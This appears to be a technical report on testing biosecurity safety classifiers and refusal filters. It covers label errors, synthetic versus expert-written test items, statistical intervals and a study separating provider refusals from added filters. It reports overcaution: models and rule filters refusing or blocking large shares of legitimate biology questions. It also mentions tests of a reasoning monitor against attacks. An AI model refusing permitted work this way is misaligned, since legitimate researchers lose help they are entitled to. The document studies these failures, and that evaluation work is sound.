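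Outside testers rarely know what a commercial classifier was trained on. They can write items on subjects that are likely to be new to it, but only the developer can confirm that the training set contained no similar examples.

### Keeping only the items that classifiers fail

The quickest way to make a test set harder is to run a current classifier on a large pool of items and keep those it gets wrong. This saves experts from spending time on items that every classifier handles easily. But it also selects items with incorrect labels, because a good classifier's output won't match those labels.

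Suppose 3% of the items in a pool of 1,000 have the wrong label. The classifier errs on 5% of the correctly labelled items. It also disagrees with 95% of the wrong labels, because it usually gives the right answer for those items.

| | In the pool | Kept after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 970 | 48.5 |
| Wrong label | 30 | 28.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 |

Selection has raised the share of wrong labels from 3% to 37%. A perfect classifier would score only 63% on the new test, and a classifier trained on these items would learn many mistakes.

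If *m* is the share of wrong labels in the pool and *e* is the classifier's error rate, the share of wrong labels among the selected items is

m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e]

The problem becomes worse as classifiers improve. With 3% of labels wrong in the pool, the results are:

| Error rate of the selecting classifier | Items kept | Share with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 312 | 7% |
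| 5% | 77 | 37% |
| 3% | 58 | 50% |
| 1% | 39 | 75% |

When the classifier is exactly as reliable as the labels, half the selected items are mislabelled. The first row could represent a program that only matches keywords. Selecting the items that such a program gets wrong removes many of the easy ones, and far fewer of the selected items are mislabelled. It also directly targets the shortcut of relying on keywords.

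These figures assume that the classifier is equally accurate on items with right and wrong labels. In practice, wrong labels are probably more common near the policy's boundary, where classifiers also make more mistakes. SecureBio found that cautious models' over-refusals were concentrated there. The exact percentages will therefore vary, but selection will still favour wrong labels as long as the classifier is right more than half the time.

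#### Blind relabelling

The remedy is to have experts relabel the selected items without seeing the original label or the classifier's answer. The tester should mix in some items that the classifier got right. Otherwise, the experts will know that the classifier and the label disagree on every item, which could influence their decisions.

If the new labels were wrong 3% of the time, independently of the old ones, and the tester kept only items whose old and new labels matched, about 47 correctly labelled items and one mislabelled item would remain. Two experts, each spending five minutes per item, could relabel all 77 items in about 13 hours of combined work.

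Experts who check the labels may repeat the original labellers' mistakes on borderline items if they have similar training. If they repeated half of the original errors, about 14 mislabelled items would remain, or 23% of the test. Experts from a different organisation who consult the written policy are less likely to repeat the errors. Their reasons for disagreeing with an original label are worth recording because they may reveal an ambiguity in the policy.

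#### Bias against the selecting classifier

A test set made of items that one classifier got wrong is unfair to that classifier, even if every label is correct. Suppose classifiers A and B each err on 5% of the pool, and their errors are unrelated. If the tester keeps the 47 or so correctly labelled items that A fails, A scores zero and B gets about 45 right, although the two are equally accurate on the pool. Selecting with B would reverse the result. Other classifiers built on the same underlying model as A would also be at a disadvantage, because they probably share some of its weaknesses.

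The same bias can exaggerate a developer's progress. OpenAI's test of its reasoning monitor included attacks that an earlier version had missed. These attacks are useful for checking whether the new monitor still has the old weaknesses. But a new version that was no better overall would still beat the old one on them if it made different mistakes. A classifier whose answers vary between runs can appear to improve without being changed.

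To compare classifiers fairly, a tester can use several other classifiers, which are not part of the comparison, to select the test items. The selected items show where classifiers fail. The tester should also keep a random sample of the original pool and report its results separately, to estimate how often classifiers fail on the whole pool.

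## Synthetic and human-authored test items compared

Selecting hard items requires a large pool of candidates, which experts are slow to write. The alternative is synthetic items, which a language model can write or a program can build from a template, as in RefusalBench. The table compares items written by a language model with items written by people.

| | Synthetic items | Human-authored items |
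|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low, until someone has to check them | About $175 each under the assumptions used earlier |
| Number | Thousands | Usually a few hundred |
| Coverage | As wide as the list of topics the model works from | Uneven, but can include dangers on no developer's list |
| Realism | Often too tidy, complete and long | Closer to real use, though experts do not write like novices |
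| Variety | Many wordings of a limited range of ideas | More ideas, in the styles of a few authors |
| Label accuracy | About 73% to 93% of items valid in studies from other fields | Usually better, but experts disagree near the boundary |
| Hazard of production | Needs a model that will write dangerous requests, and could write many more | A few specialists handle a small number of items |
| Risk of leakage | Cheap to replace, but may closely resemble training data from the same model | Expensive to replace after a leak |

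### Tests built from documents

A language model makes fewer mistakes when it works from a reliable document. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) split documents into sections and had a model suggest topics for each section. The model then wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of the answer for every topic. An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive generator, cost about $16, including testing other models on the questions. That is less than a tenth of the assumed cost of one expert-written request.

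The researchers compared these tests with human-written ones using 12 public collections of passages and questions, mostly on general knowledge. They tested models on the human-written questions and on new questions that five language models wrote from the same passages. On multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical order). On open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot, the correlation was only 0.61. The models' accuracy on the two multiple-choice tests had a correlation of 0.74.

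The accuracy correlation was 0.82 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions but 0.28 with GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions were so easy that nearly every model got them right. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that very long questions reveal too much.

These correlations may make the method look better than it is. A language model had reworded most of the human questions and added wrong answer options, so the two tests were more alike than their origins suggest. The tested models also varied widely in size, and even a crude test can rank very different models correctly.

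A filter test has to estimate each classifier's recall accurately as well as rank the classifiers. If a synthetic test gave every classifier a recall 20 percentage points higher than a human-authored test did, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly, but every developer would overestimate its filter's recall.

In a further experiment, Majurski and Matuszek used free textbooks to generate questions imitating six subjects, including biology, from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The correlation between accuracy on the synthetic questions and accuracy on the originals was 0.78. In a manual check, 111 of 120 synthetic questions and answers were completely correct.

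That is encouraging for tests of biological knowledge, but a textbook can't show whether a filter should flag a question. Documents are more useful for writing hard negatives, because a model can turn the methods section of a published study into realistic questions about legitimate work. Experts would still have to check the labels. The documents needed to write realistic positives would often be hazardous themselves.

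### Valid items can be too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two human-written reading-comprehension datasets. The instructions for the human writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones and added automatic filters. With these changes, 72.8% of the questions for one dataset and 88.7% for the other followed the rules. All 16 questions in an earlier trial for the second dataset had followed them, so a very small spot check can miss many errors.

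The researchers also asked the model to make small edits to passages, usually ones that change the answer to a question about the passage. Specialists in language technology generally preferred the model's edits to the human ones because the model followed the guidelines more closely. But the human edits were harder for the models tested, and those models ranked differently on the two versions. Reviewers who check only whether each item follows the guidelines can therefore approve a test that is too easy.

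Results on synthetic text can also mislead when language models act as judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a substantial gap between how well they mark synthetic mathematical reasoning and how well they mark real students' work.

### Comparisons in safety testing

Synthetic items are not always easier than human-written ones. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about medical advice and self-harm written by people, by a language model with ordinary instructions, and by the researchers' own system, also called NodeSyn. The system divides a subject into detailed topics using a model trained on 2,576 expert examples, searches for documents about each topic, and uses details from them to write questions.

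The table shows the average failure rate across four language models. A failure was a medical answer with no warning or disclosure, or an unsafe answer about self-harm.

| Source of questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Language model with ordinary instructions | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The gap between the two synthetic sets is good evidence that the generation method matters. The comparison with human questions is weaker evidence. For self-harm, the human set came from a 2021 study on detecting suicidal thoughts in forum posts, and those posts were not written to test a chatbot. A language model also graded the answers, and reviewers found grading errors in 8.6% of a sample of 700, which is higher than several of the measured failure rates.

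A test set with a higher failure rate isn't necessarily a better test of a classifier. One safety classifier passed 56% of NodeSyn's self-harm questions as safe but only 14% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the classifier, but some of NodeSyn's questions take the point of view of researchers and healthcare professionals, and a classifier should probably pass many of those. The questions have no labels for whether a classifier should pass them, so the 56% could include both missed dangers and correct decisions.

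None of these comparisons covers biosecurity, and there may be no published comparison that does. The closest evidence in biology is indirect, such as the theme in BioTIER that specialists included but most models missed.

### Training on synthetic text and testing on real text

Clinical notes provide a more direct measure of how much synthetic text differs from real text. In *Dual Align*, Li, Wang and Yu (2025) trained classifiers to find sentences describing signs of Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4 wrote notes for invented patients, using symptom patterns from real records, and a language model labelled the sentences. The researchers tested every classifier on human-labelled sentences from real notes.

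| Source of positives in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Human-labelled and synthetic | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic only | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Synthetic data was useful when added to human-labelled data but was a poor replacement for it, even though there were about 20 times as many synthetic sentences. Most of the benefit came from the first 40% of the synthetic data.

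The synthetic-only classifier's reported accuracy was 0.82. There were five negatives for every positive, so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.83. At that ratio, the precision and recall in the table imply that the synthetic-only classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of negatives, compared with about 2% for the classifier trained on human labels.

Several features of the synthetic data could explain the poor result. Two clinical experts judged about 85% of the synthetic labels to be correct. The researchers also deliberately included five times as many symptoms per note as real notes contain. The negative examples appear to have come from real notes in every version, so the synthetic-only classifier could have learned to tell GPT-4's style from a doctor's.

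This experiment was about training data, but it is also relevant to testing. Only the real notes could reveal the weakness, because a held-out part of the synthetic data would have had the same faults as the rest.

### The circularity objection

The most serious objection to synthetic tests concerns developers who use one family of language models for everything. It goes as follows:

1. Every model family has blind spots, which are kinds of dangerous request that its models do not recognise or do not think of writing.
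2. If one of these models writes the training data, the classifier sees few examples from the blind spot and learns to let such requests through.
3. If a model from the same family writes the test, the test contains few of these requests.
4. If a model from the same family also decides the correct answers, it labels any that do appear as harmless, so a classifier that passes them seems to be right.

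The test therefore misses the classifier's failures in the blind spot. Suppose 10% of dangerous requests fall in the blind spot, and the classifier catches 5% of those and 95% of the rest. Its true recall is 86%, but a test with no items from the blind spot would measure it as 95%. Adding more items of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 95% figure without correcting it.

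The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how large the blind spots are and how far the models share them. Some evidence suggests that language models can be poor judges of biological hazard. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used specialised programs to check whether protein sequences from language models were plausible and likely to be toxic. The best language-model judge recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that those programs flagged. The programs' results are predictions, not laboratory findings, so some disagreements may be the programs' mistakes. Judging a raw sequence is also harder than judging a request in ordinary English.

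A cancer study illustrates the problem and how hard it is to prove. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that rate the urgency of patients' search queries. Two oncologists graded 90 real queries and 110 written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two open-weight OpenAI models agreed almost perfectly with the oncologists on the synthetic queries, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.99, but their agreement on urgency was only 0.64 to 0.89 on the real ones. A probe trained partly on queries from Google's Gemini did about equally well on both kinds.

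One would expect this pattern if OpenAI models could easily judge one another's writing. But many of the synthetic queries described clear emergencies or suicidal intent, which are easier to grade than borderline cases. The researchers also accepted synthetic queries only after another OpenAI model had confirmed their grades, which favoured queries that such models could classify. And they chose the probe's settings using the real queries, which raised its score on those.

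Studies of self-bias, the tendency of a model to score too well on tests it writes or grades, also give partial support. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes bias in writing the test from bias in judging the answers, and notes that the two may compound when one model does both. But *Silencer* (2025) found that some models did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks. Using one model family throughout is therefore a reason to suspect that scores are inflated, but it does not guarantee that they are.

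### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

A developer can generate training data with one company's model and test data with another's, as Řeháček and colleagues did. This removes shortcuts based on one model's style and exposes blind spots specific to one model family. It does not expose gaps that many families share. Such gaps seem to exist, since models from several companies missed the same theme in the benchmark by Marshall and colleagues.

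Having several models check each label removes many mistakes, but it can also remove the most informative items. To test the classifier Llama Guard, *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) kept only synthetic examples on which at least two of three language models agreed with the intended label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a similar filter for training data, which discards an item labelled unsafe if the judges do not recognise it as unsafe.

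Suppose a pool has 900 ordinary positives and 100 from a blind spot. Each of three judges recognises 95% of the ordinary positives and 10% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would keep about 893 ordinary positives and only 3 from the blind spot. The blind spot's share of the test would fall from 10% to 0.3%. With a single judge, about 10 of its items would survive. Selecting the items that a classifier gets wrong, as described in the previous section, has the opposite problem of collecting mislabelled items. Both methods need experts to review the items where the models and the labels disagree.

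Source documents can lead a model to write test items on subjects it would not otherwise have covered. But the model still selects which parts of a document to use, and someone has to choose the documents. If the collection contains nothing about a particular danger, the test will probably omit it too.

Experts who review synthetic items can correct labels and reject implausible items, but they are much less likely to notice what is missing from the set, particularly if they see the items one at a time. In the cancer study, an oncologist accepted nearly all the synthetic queries as plausible, although they were easier for the language models than real ones. Many projects skip this review. Of the 59 biomedical studies covered in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), only 44.1% had people assess the data.

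Expert labels can also reveal errors that a model's labels hide. In the cancer study, replacing GPT-5.4's labels with the oncologists' changed the probe's scores for medical and psychological urgency by at most 0.04. But on the sensitive-topics scale, GPT-5.4's labels had made the probe look better by 0.15.

### When a model refuses to write positives

A language model may refuse to write a realistic dangerous request, or write a milder one instead. AI companies can use helpful-only models, as Anthropic did for its synthetic training data, but outside testers usually have to rely on models trained to refuse, whose refusal rates vary widely. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 20 of 32 models refused fewer than 5% of requests to design toxins, while five refused more than 90%. Writing test items is a different task, but a tester's results could also depend on which model writes them.

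In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model for equal numbers of mild and severe positives, and the model refuses to write most of the severe ones.

| | Mild positives | Severe positives |
|---|---|---|
| Items the tester asks for | 500 | 500 |
| Items the model writes | 475 | 100 |
| Classifier's recall | 60% | 90% |

The finished set is 83% mild, and the classifier's recall on it is 65%, compared with 75% on the set the tester wanted. The skew makes this classifier look worse because mild positives are close to the policy's boundary. The same skew could make a classifier look better if the severe requests were more technical and harder to recognise. Reporting recall separately for each level of severity would show the imbalance, but 100 severe items might still be the least dangerous requests in the severe category.

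A softened request is also mislabelled if it keeps the label of the category it was meant to represent. For example, a model might turn a request for practical help into a question about the history of a disease. A filter that correctly passed the question would then appear to have missed a dangerous request.

People write mild items too, sometimes on purpose. *BioRefusalAudit* aims for each of its public prompts to be "sayable in a university biology lecture". Prompts this mild are safe to publish, but they can't be used to measure recall on the most dangerous requests.

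### The case against human items

Human-written tests aren't necessarily good. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal each reflect the knowledge and habits of a small group, and BioTIER's first round of prompts had gaps.

Writers also get tired and repeat themselves. Gill and colleagues note that crowdworkers often reuse the same patterns to maximise their hourly pay. Specialists who write biosecurity items have different incentives, but their fortieth question on a topic is still likely to resemble the earlier ones. Rashid and colleagues point out that people writing about subjects such as self-harm can also suffer psychologically from repeatedly imagining traumatic situations. That burden is probably smaller for most biology questions.

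Expert labels depend on clear instructions. The two oncologists initially disagreed about topic sensitivity on 101 of 200 queries. 100 of those disagreements concerned the same boundary, and adding one rule resolved them. With only one oncologist, the researchers might never have noticed the ambiguity, and the labels would have followed that person's interpretation.

Experts can imitate a novice or an attacker, but an outside team has no collection of real dangerous requests to compare the imitations with. Even real queries can contain too few serious cases. Řeháček and colleagues found only 28 clear medical emergencies and two statements of suicidal intent in nearly 80,000 searches, so they had to use synthetic queries for most of the serious cases.

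### A workable division of labour

Experts are most valuable for deciding what to test and where the boundary lies, while language models are good at producing variations and counting what a set already covers. A developer or outside tester could divide the work like this:

1. Experts write seed items and boundary cases under a written policy. They include dangers that are missing from the developer's own list, and write positives and negatives on each topic.
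2. A language model rates the items for features such as detail and apparent skill, as in BioTIER. Experts then write more items where coverage is thin.
3. Models write variants of the seeds with different lengths, tones and levels of skill. The tester uses a different model family from the one that wrote the classifier's training data, if that is known, and records each variant's seed.
4. Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the intended label or who wrote the item.
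5. The tester reports results separately for human items, synthetic variants and any real queries.

Suppose experts write 100 items and models turn them into 900 variants. At the rates assumed earlier, writing and reviewing the 100 items would take 175 hours. Relabelling a sample of 300 items would take another 50 hours if two experts each spent five minutes per item, bringing the total cost to about $22,500. Having experts write and review all 1,000 items would take 1,750 hours and cost $175,000.

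The sample for relabelling should include some human-written items. If the experts reject the labels of 12% of the variants and 5% of the human-written items, the 5% is a rough measure of ordinary disagreement. The other seven points suggest that rewriting changed the meaning of some requests. The tester should then have experts check all the variants, or at least those of the worst-affected seeds. Relabelling can also make older datasets usable. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection of existing safety datasets that its developers relabelled in two phases, with people deciding the difficult cases.

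Reporting by origin prevents the more numerous synthetic items from hiding a poor result, as in this invented example:

| Who wrote the positives | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 70% |
| Language models | 900 | 95% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 92.5% |

Řeháček and colleagues followed this principle by using the real queries for their main results and reporting the combined figures alongside them. In the invented example, the tester should check how the classifier handles variants of the 30 expert items it missed. If it catches most of the variants, the model that rewrote the items may have made the danger more obvious or moved the wording closer to the training data. If it misses the variants too, the subject is more likely to be the problem than the wording, and the developer should check whether the policy and training data cover that subject.

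## How much a small test set can show

Expert-written test sets are small, so chance has a large effect on their results. A classifier that catches 70 of 100 positives might catch 64 or 76 of another 100 like them. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range for the true rate, which is the share the classifier would catch from an unlimited supply of similar items. If evaluators repeated a test many times with new items and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

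Many published results don't include confidence intervals. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, researchers have largely treated scores as exact measurements.

### Three cases

In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of 33 dangerous tasks, or 76%. For a share p of n items, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

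where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 59% to 87%, so the classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from one in eight to two in five.

Llama Guard 4 also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate tasks (Wilson interval 40% to 69%). Combining this interval with the one for dangerous tasks gives a range of about −1 to 40 percentage points for the difference between the two rates. The test therefore can't quite rule out that the classifier flags dangerous and legitimate tasks equally often. It was also the best of six classifiers, and the best score in a group is more likely than the others to have been raised by chance.

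Now suppose a classifier caught all 33 dangerous tasks. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 100% to 100%, as if 33 items had proved the classifier perfect. An exact method instead finds the miss rate m at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)³³ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 8.7%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. The formula gives a one-sided 95% limit because it sets only an upper bound on the miss rate. It is approximately 3/n, which gives 9.1%.

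The textbook interval also does badly in less extreme cases. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

Finally, suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Solving (1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05 for n shows that the filter must process about 3,000 legitimate items without a false alarm. The table applies the same formula to the test sets described earlier.

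| Items, with no errors on any | Highest error rate the result allows |
|---|---|
| 33 (LatchBio's dangerous tasks) | 8.7% |
| 40 (LatchBio's legitimate tasks) | 7.2% |
| 144 (BioTIER's benign prompts) | 2.1% |
| 398 (BioTIER's dangerous prompts) | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false alarm would raise the number of items needed to about 4,740. Even a filter with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, would have only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 items, so a developer should plan for a larger test. A claim about virologists would need thousands of virology questions, and writing and reviewing 3,000 would cost $525,000 at the rate assumed earlier.

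### Comparing two classifiers

When two classifiers run on the same items, only the items on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose A catches 28 of 33 positives and B catches 24, with six caught only by A and two caught only by B. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better.

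*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models item by item in this way, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and the comparison removes that shared variation. In Miller's example, if two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third.

### Why variants do not count as independent

The formulas above assume that each item is a separate draw. Ten rewordings of one request are not, because a classifier that misses one of them will probably miss several others. If a test has N items in groups of m variants, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the test is worth about

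N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent items. The table shows an invented test with 300 positives, written as ten variants of each of 30 seeds, on which a classifier has a recall of 90%.

| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent independent items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 55 | ±8.0 points |
| 1 | 30 | ±10.7 points |

Nobody has to guess the correlation, because evaluators can estimate its effect from the results. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of items in the same group:

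SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. If a classifier tends to succeed or fail on whole groups, most of these products are positive and the error grows.

Miller found that this correction can be large. MGSM, a mathematics test, consists of 250 questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 questions give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

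The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered intervals were also wrong on small tests, and a Bayesian model that included the groups did better. For a test with only 30 seeds, writing more seeds helps more than any statistical method.

Repeating runs reduces the noise from a model's random variation, but not the uncertainty from which items happened to be in the test. LatchBio took the majority verdict from three runs, which gave 33 dangerous results per classifier. Counting each run as a separate result would have given 99 and narrowed Llama Guard 4's interval to 66–83%, even though no new tasks had been added.

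### Choosing the threshold on the test set

A developer who tries many thresholds on a test set and reports the accuracy at the best one will usually overstate the classifier's accuracy, because that threshold fits chance features of the test items as well as the real difference between positives and negatives. The overstatement is larger in small tests, where one or two items can decide which threshold is best.

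Medical researchers have measured this effect well. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and, in every sample, chose the questionnaire cutoff that maximised Youden's J. This overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. About one person in ten had major depression, so the smaller samples contained about ten positives and the larger ones about 100. Most biosecurity test sets contain tens or low hundreds of positives.

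LatchBio tried every threshold for Shieldstral on the 73 test tasks themselves. Choosing a threshold on the test data should have favoured the classifier, but the most accurate threshold flagged nothing, which makes LatchBio's negative finding stronger.

A separate calibration set prevents this only if the threshold then stays fixed. If the developer adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, the test set has become another calibration set, and the final figure has to be measured on new items.

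### Which layer deserves the credit

A provider's own refusals can make an added filter look selective, so even a statistically sound interval can describe the wrong component. Mahato measured the effects of the refusals and the filter separately in a study that ran from July to August 2026, and fixed the tasks, filters and pass rules for the later stages before collecting any results.

For each request, P is 1 if the provider refuses and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the added filter intervenes, meaning that it warns, redacts or refuses. The final outcome is

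I = P + (1 − P)D

The factor (1 − P) is there because the filter can act only on requests that the provider lets through. Let P_d and P_b be the shares of dangerous and benign requests that the provider refuses, and F_d and F_b the shares on which only the filter intervenes. J for the whole system then splits exactly in two:

J = (P_d − P_b) + (F_d − F_b)

The formula also implies that the system's intervention rate on legitimate requests is at least as high as the provider's own refusal rate, because a filter cannot undo a provider's refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a third of the Bio Over-Refusal questions, so no system that added a filter to it could have met the study's 20% limit.

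#### Two passes out of six

Mahato combined two models with three filters: a Claude model, a Gemini model and a set of rules about wording and format. A configuration passed if the upper bound on the intervention rate for LAB-Bench's everyday biology questions was at most 20% and the lower bound on J for RefusalBench was above zero. The study's overall hypothesis required at least two configurations to pass.

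| Model | Filter | Upper bound, LAB-Bench | J in points (lower bound) | Filter's share of J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude | None within limit | 10.6 (2.1) | −44.7 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini | 14.3% | 51.1 (34.0) | −4.3 | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Rules | 12.8% | 55.3 (38.3) | 0.0 | Pass |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude | None within limit | −72.3 (−87.2) | −72.3 | Fail |
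| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini | 17.2% | 6.4 (−12.8) | +6.4 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rules | 14.3% | 2.1 (−17.0) | +2.1 | Fail |

Two configurations passed, which nominally supports the hypothesis. But neither filter improved on the 55.3 points that came from the provider's refusals alone, so both passes reflect the same finding about Opus 4.5. The filters had more room to improve the result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose provider refused nothing, but neither the Gemini filter nor the rules achieved a J clearly above zero.

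Much of the damage the other filters did came from malformed replies. Mahato counted a malformed reply as an intervention on a benign request and as a miss on a dual-use one. The Claude filter gave malformed replies to 62% of the Opus requests that reached it and 72% of the Gemini ones. On Opus, every valid reply from the Claude and Gemini filters allowed the answer, so even the −4.3 points came from malformed replies rather than judgements about biology. Counting malformed replies as errors is reasonable in a test of a working system, but the results are weak evidence of whether these models can recognise danger.

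Mahato worked out the split after seeing the results. The split only rearranges actions that the study had already recorded, so this is not the weakness it would be in a new hypothesis test.

#### What the rules responded to

Results from an earlier, exploratory stage help explain why the rules added so little. A version that scored only the model's answer intervened on 97.7% of legitimate biology questions. The combined version, which also scored the request, intervened on 72% of them. It also intervened slightly more often on benign RefusalBench prompts than on dual-use ones.

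The combined version relied mostly on the form of the answer, including whether it had numbered steps. Removing the check for exact values changed 10% of its decisions, and removing the measure of how many numbers the answer contained changed 7%. Removing any single feature of the request changed fewer than 1%. Numbered steps and exact values are normal in any good laboratory protocol, so the rules treated practical writing as dangerous.

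The higher threshold in the later test stopped most of this over-blocking because the rules then rarely intervened. With Opus, they intervened on none of the 107 LAB-Bench test questions. A filter that did nothing would have met a limit on false positives alone, so the pass rule also had to include J.

#### The 104 unused pairs

Mahato then tested the two passing configurations, with their thresholds fixed, on 104 BioCalibrate pairs that the study had not used before. The limit for interventions on benign questions was again 20%.

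| | Benign (of 104) | Upper bound, benign | Adversarial (of 104) | J in points (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 31 | Not tested | 92 | 58.7 |
| With Gemini filter | 42 | 51.8% | 92 | 48.1 (35.6) |
| With rules | 31 | 40.9% | 95 | 61.5 (51.0) |

Both systems distinguished between benign and adversarial questions, but both far exceeded the limit on benign refusals. The provider alone had refused 31 benign questions, or 30%, so no added filter could have met the limit. The Gemini filter's 11 extra interventions all came from malformed replies. The rules caught three more adversarial questions without blocking any more benign ones, but three is too few to show a real benefit.

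These bounds treat the pairs as independent, although many share a seed. If the 104 pairs came from 30 seeds, even perfect correlation within each seed would not quite double the margins of error, and both lower bounds on J would stay well above zero. This clustering is therefore unlikely to reverse the finding on this benchmark, but it leaves open whether the finding would hold for new topics.

Mahato also planned to repeat the test with a model from another provider, but that model was unavailable, and the rules fixed in advance did not allow a substitute.

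#### Judging what is left in an answer

An intervention may not remove the dangerous part of an answer; a redaction, for example, might delete the numbers but leave the method. Mahato therefore used pairs of answers that differed by a small, known edit to test whether language models could judge how much practical detail an answer contained. The edits used placeholders instead of real biology.

Three models scored the answers on several criteria at once. To qualify, each model had to detect the direction of the change at least 90% of the time overall and at least 80% of the time on every criterion. The models detected it 36% to 59% of the time overall, and 0% to 22% of the time on their worst criterion. Because none qualified, the study reports no conclusion about what information the filters removed.

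The question format explains part of the failure. When the judges answered a single question about whether one answer had more, less or the same amount of a particular detail, they agreed with the known edit 79% to 93% of the time. Mahato had decided in advance that this version could not qualify a judge. In a later experiment with new answers, agreement was only 72% with a similar format. The format is promising for future tests, but noticing an added sentence is much easier than judging whether that sentence would help someone cause harm.

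### From a benchmark to real users

An interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Real users may ask questions of a different kind from these.

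Suppose a filter catches 95% of plainly worded dangerous requests and 45% of technical ones. On a benchmark with nine plain requests for every technical one, its recall is 90%, and with 3,000 items the margin of error is only about one point. If half the dangerous requests in real use are technical, recall there is 70%. A larger benchmark with the same mix would reduce the margin of error but still overstate recall in real use.

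The good results of Mahato's passing configurations on LAB-Bench did not carry over to RefusalBench's benign prompts. Real attackers also adapt to a filter, while benchmark items stay the same.

Hidden test data solves a different part of the problem by preventing developers from training on the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Someone still has to make the hidden items resemble real use.

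### Detection and biological risk

A filter reduces biological risk if fewer people manage to cause harm because of it. Recall does not measure this, and neither did any test in Mahato's study. Blocking a question reduces risk only if the answer would have been correct, would have removed a real obstacle for someone with harmful intentions, and was not easy to find elsewhere.

A filter's recall on individual requests also differs from its chance of stopping a person. If someone needed answers to five separate questions and the filter caught each with a probability of 80%, independently, the chance of getting all five would be about 0.03%. Rephrasing blocked questions would raise that chance, and someone who needed only one answer would have a 20% chance of getting it on the first try. Studies that measure what people can accomplish with and without a model come closer to measuring risk, although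 they too have to use harmless stand-in tasks.

High recall on well-labelled items still matters, because a filter that misses most dangerous questions can do little to reduce risk. It supports a claim about how well the filter detects such questions.

### What a test report should state

Other fields already have reporting standards. *STARD 2015* is a checklist for studies of medical tests. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, its 30 items include the test's intended use, its cutoffs, the handling of missing results and confidence intervals. A similar checklist for dentistry, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, requires authors to distinguish cutoffs they chose in advance from those they found in the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria for reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the information it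 covers also matters for filters, though it was not written for them.

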